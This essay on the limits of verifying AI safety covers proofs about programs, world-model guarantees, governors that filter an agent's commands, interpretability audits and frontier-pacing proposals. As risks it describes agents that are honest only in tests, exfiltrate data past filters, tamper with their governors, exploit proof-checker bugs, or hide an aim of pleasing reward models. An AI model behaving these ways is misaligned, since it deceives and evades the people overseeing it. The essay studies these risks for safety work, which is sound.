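Sixty different numbers can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁸¹ orders, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could test a sorting program on all of them, but a proof that the program sorts correctly covers them, along with lists of every other length. Someone can check the proof without being able to say what the program will do at its fortieth step on a given list.

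Both parts of the requirement matter. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first part, so a developer who forgot the second could validly prove that a useless program meets the specification.

The proof is short because a person wrote the program as a simple loop, with a property that stays true after each step. The research agent's weights came from training, so there may be no short proof about them.

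### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for giving AI systems guarantees of this general kind. It has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. It may supply a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

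Suppose the company wants to be sure that its research agent won't fill the cluster's shared disk, which holds 100 terabytes and has 40 in use. The specification is that usage stays below 100 terabytes until a clean-up on Friday. According to the world model, each command writes at most 10 gigabytes, the agent can run at most 5,000 commands before Friday, and nothing else writes to the disk. Usage can then reach at most

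40 + 5,000 × 0.01 = 90 terabytes,

so the disk will not fill up, whatever commands the agent chooses.

Most commands write far less than 10 gigabytes, so the model overestimates their possible effects. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend doing this where feasible, because the guarantee still holds when the estimate is too high. But, as with eBPF, the verifier then rejects some safe systems. If the model assumed that each command could write 20 gigabytes, the worst case would be 140 terabytes and the proof would fail, even if the agent never wrote more than one terabyte in total.

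An error in the other direction is more serious. If a colleague's experiment also writes to the disk, the disk may fill up although the proof contains no mistake. Let *ε* be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the world model and specification are right, and let *δ* be the probability that one of them is wrong. Then

P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

If *ε* is one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the modellers left out something important, the company can claim only that the risk is below about 1%. Großmann makes this objection to guaranteed safe AI and adds that having an accurate enough world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

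Dalrymple and colleagues reply to part of this worry by pointing out that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's use require, so it need not describe the whole world. For example, a guarantee about disk space would not require a theory of human psychology, but a guarantee that the agent will never manipulate its users probably would.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research that could let people prove more about a system. Researchers could extract algorithms that a network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code that people can verify. The rewritten system would be less capable, because the code would not capture all of the network's knowledge. Similarly, a physicist can typically program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not how she recognises her mother. Engineers could also build systems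 from small verified parts, starting with the hardware.

### From commands to consequences

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that proofs about an agent do not extend to the outcomes people care about. He represents an agent by its history of inputs and actions, and rules for its behaviour by the set *G* of good histories. An agent passes if, after any good history, its next action keeps the history in *G*. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check this for every agent. Jilk accepts that developers may be able to prove that a particular agent passes, and that this is easy for an agent that never does anything. For an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover every possible history of inputs, and developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code.

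A separate program that Jilk calls a deontological governor would be much easier to verify. It reads the history and the agent's next proposed action, allows the action if it follows the rules, and otherwise substitutes one that does. The filter on the research agent's commands is a simple governor. Developers can verify a governor once, and the result still holds however much the agent learns.

But the rules must also stop the agent from tampering with the governor or creating a successor that has none. Whether a successor will always follow the rules is undecidable in general. The developers could require every successor to use the same governor, but that would limit successors to the same kinds of input and output. Jilk also doubts that a program could always recognise whether an agent had installed the governor properly.

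Even a perfect governor checks only commands, not their consequences, which depend on physical systems that may be chaotic and on people, who are even harder to model. Jilk's example is the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods can never be complete, and an agent that gained from killing would find a method not on it. A rule against causing death needs no such list, but someone has to define "cause", which raises further problems about responsibility and risk.

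Jilk particularly criticises projects that verify only an agent's high-level decisions. In his extreme example, developers build a component that always outputs "good action" and prove that it does so. The agent then has provably good intentions, but the rest of its code determines what it does.

This objection is much stronger for some requirements than for others. Sending data out of the company is an event on a computer network, so a proof about commands and connections comes close to ruling out the harm itself. Other harms happen years later, after facts have changed. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen, which no verifier could have included in its world model, then turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same ability could help someone do harm.

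Dalrymple and colleagues' framework handles requirements of the first kind fairly well, because its world model can cover the network as well as the agent, and it allows probabilities where certainty is impossible. For distant harms, it describes what a guarantee would look like, but a developer would need a world model that nobody has.

### How large are the systems that people have proved?

The best-known proofs about real software concern programs far smaller than a language model. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. The aircraft collision-avoidance neural networks that Katz and colleagues checked had 300 ReLUs each. Later tools have been used on image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to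 prove a narrow property, such as that tiny changes to a picture cannot change its label. Kimi K2.6, a language model, has a trillion weights. Großmann concludes that general guarantees for complex systems in open-ended use remain unavailable.

Proofs may soon take much less work. In 2016 Jilk expected that proving each new version of an agent would remain very burdensome without a breakthrough in software theorem proving. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can do this could probably take over much of the labour in a proof like seL4's.

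People would have to trust only the proof checker, not the AI that wrote the proof. The proof can be too long for anyone to read, and Yampolskiy mentions one computer proof of 200 terabytes. But the checker has to be correct. He cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 errors per thousand lines of software, so a 2,000-line checker could contain from 5 to 100 errors unless its programmers were unusually careful. Most of these errors would never let a false proof through by accident, but an intelligent system trying to pass the check might search for one it could exploit.

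Cheap proofs would reduce *ε* but leave most of *δ*, the chance of a wrong world model or specification, untouched.

### What the model's internal activity adds

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help where more tests cannot, such as when an agent may be honest only in tests.

In one common method, researchers record a network's internal activity while it processes a large amount of text, then train a second network to describe that activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. They label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. They then strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the first network's behaviour changes as the label implies. If it doesn't, the label was wrong or incomplete.

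Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether auditors could uncover a hidden aim. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, even where it knew they were mistaken. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model. Three found the aim, using feature analysis together with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and it failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers had also planted the aim, so there was certainly something to find, and the three teams succeeded partly because they could search the training data. But the experiment shows that auditors with more access can sometimes discover a model's aim, which allows them to predict its behaviour in situations they haven't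 tested.

The value of such evidence depends on its error rates. Take the agent from the earlier example, which after a long clean test was six times as likely to be always honest as to be honest only in tests. Suppose an internal check detects test-only honesty 80% of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If the check finds nothing, the odds rise to

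6 × 0.9/0.2 = 27 to 1,

and the chance that the agent is honest only in tests falls from 14% to under 4%.

To estimate that 80%, researchers would have to use models they had deliberately trained to be honest only in tests. A flaw that arises by itself in ordinary training may look different inside the network and be harder to detect. Interpretability also helps less against strategies nobody has thought of, because the auditor has to know which features are warning signs.

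### Combining partial evidence in a safety case

A company that relied on only one of these methods would leave large gaps, so it might combine several of them in a safety case. The case starts with a claim, such as "the research agent will not send confidential data out of the company", and breaks it down into smaller claims with evidence for each:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How unpredictability weakens it |
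|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to send data out | 3,000 test assignments without an attempt | The agent may have recognised the tests |
| The filter blocks any attempt | A proof about the filter | The agent may send data by a command that the specification does not cover |
| The machines have no outside connection | An inspection of the network | The agent may find a link that the inspectors missed |
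| Staff would stop a transfer | Practice drills | The transfer may finish before anyone responds |

Suppose the company ignores the staff and estimates the other three risks. By the rule of three, the agent tries to send data out in at most 1 in 1,000 assignments. The filter misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent finds an outside connection. If these failures are independent, the risk per assignment is at most 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million.

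With a capable agent, these probabilities may not be independent. An agent clever enough to get past the filter is probably better than average at finding a hidden link. If it would find one half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 2 million. If the agent also recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, the test results are consistent with an attempt rate of up to 1 in 100, and the risk is 1 in 200,000. That is 500 times the original figure, even though none of the evidence has turned out to be false. Safety engineers already look for causes that can make several protections fail together, such as a power cut, and an AI system's intelligence can be one of these causes.

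Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that claims about AI safety need evidence in the form of a safety case, because good average scores can hide rare disasters. The evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. No finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance, so Navaie aims more modestly for a record that independent reviewers can inspect and challenge.

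Such review seems uncommon. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations. One person coded the sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks extends up to 27.8%. Even so, a company that builds a safety case on published research may be relying on results that nobody else has checked.

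### Is a small remaining risk acceptable?

Yampolskiy grants that verification can give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", but says it can never reach 100%. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) conclude that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. Their best argument is that a superintelligence would have to remain safe for as long as it existed. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 9.5% over 1,000 years. Yampolskiy also thinks that a more capable system is less likely to be predictable, controllable or verifiable, so the assurance would get weaker as the possible harm grew. Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to prove that their products are safe before releasing them, and would prefer to pause development now.

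The article's case for caution is stronger than its estimate of the danger. It describes building superintelligence as Russian roulette with a bullet in almost every chamber, and considers it almost certain that general AI will escape control. Neither claim follows from the impossibility of perfect verification. A system could be very likely to be safe even if nobody can prove it, and the article offers no calculation to show otherwise.

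Großmann's pessimism does not depend on superintelligence. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that many uses do not require perfect behaviour. He argues that this is not a solution, because rare failures add up over millions of uses, and copying or competition can spread them. A system can also do harm while following its rules. In one of his examples, a model that must not attack software is writing a secure chat program and finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used library. It avoids the flawed function with an unusual workaround, from which an observant attacker can tell where the flaw is.

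A system may also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe, as happened with Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents. People's values may also shift as they live with AI systems, so a system could influence the standard by which people judge it. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, clear human responsibility and institutions that can recover from harm, instead of a single certificate. Much of this is compatible with treating AI as a risk to be managed, despite the title of Großmann's paper.

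Supporters of bounded risk can point to aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rather than proof that a crash is impossible. Requiring certainty would rule out aircraft, medicines and nearly all software. Doing without a technology also means losing its benefits, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects great benefits from AI in medicine, science and reducing poverty. Jilk, whom Yampolskiy cites on the limits of verification, thinks that comparing risks with perfect safety diverts effort from what people can control.

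The comparison with aviation gives a good reason to accept a small risk, but it doesn't help establish that the risk is small. Navaie uses the one-in-a-billion figure only as an analogy, because AI alignment lacks a long record of failures, a well-defined list of ways to fail, and stable conditions. The aviation industry also learns from its crashes. A company can likewise learn from its research agent's false reports, so bounded risk is a workable standard for that kind of harm, but an estimate of the risk of permanent loss of control would have to be right the first time.

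### Slowing down while the evidence catches up

In late November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing the most advanced AI work while safety methods improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes risks can never be zero but the right choices can make them very small. He compares the opposing view to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His essay outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. The legislation would also control the pace of the most advanced development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.

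Anthropic has begun to act on these principles on its own. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Landymore, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

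These periods are short if the company spends them only on testing. In 14 days, 1,000 copies of the research agent could each complete four three-day assignments. If none of the 4,000 assignments contained a false report, the company could conclude only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,300. Six weeks without a false report would lower that limit to about 1 in 4,700. Extra time is more valuable for work that tests can't replace, such as securing the weights or examining the model's internal activity.

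The 14-day wait lengthens a four-month cycle between models by only 12%, but it would matter more if AI development became much faster. If every new model has to wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however intelligent the models are. This limit holds without anyone having to predict the models' actions. It doesn't cover improvements that a company makes without a new frontier model, such as by giving an existing one better tools.

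Critics of Amodei's plan mostly want him to go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably also require an international agreement. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careful operation solves most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. How much slowdown is needed depends mainly on how long it will take to learn to verify systems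 more capable than people. A modest slowdown by the leading companies might be enough if that takes a year or two, but a six-week slowdown will make almost no difference if it takes decades.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their reason: people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This is a sensible response to Vinge's principle, because keeping the gap between people and the system small makes people more likely to understand its strategies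 when they see them, even if they could not have thought of them.

Such a limit requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity along with other measurements. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss. If the loss is *L* bits per token, perplexity is 2^*L*, so a model with a loss of 2 bits is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

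Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Altman and Brockman's article four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other rules would need to make up for. Loss measures the result of pretraining but not what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a 22-point difference represents more than a year and a half of progress.

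A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. That could make their models harder to verify, since o3 began to reason more about tests and graders during this kind of training. Companies could also find better training methods while they waited, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They warn that companies could game it, because a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, since it at least involves a definite number. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining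 as a difficulty, so he and Kaplan seem to disagree more about how useful the limit would be than about the facts.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether he is right will depend on the milestones. If the condition for raising a limit is only "sufficient safeguards", each company can decide for itself when it has met it. A company would find it much harder to wrongly claim to have met the condition if an outside body planted hidden aims in 100 test models and the company's auditors had to find the aim in 95 of them.
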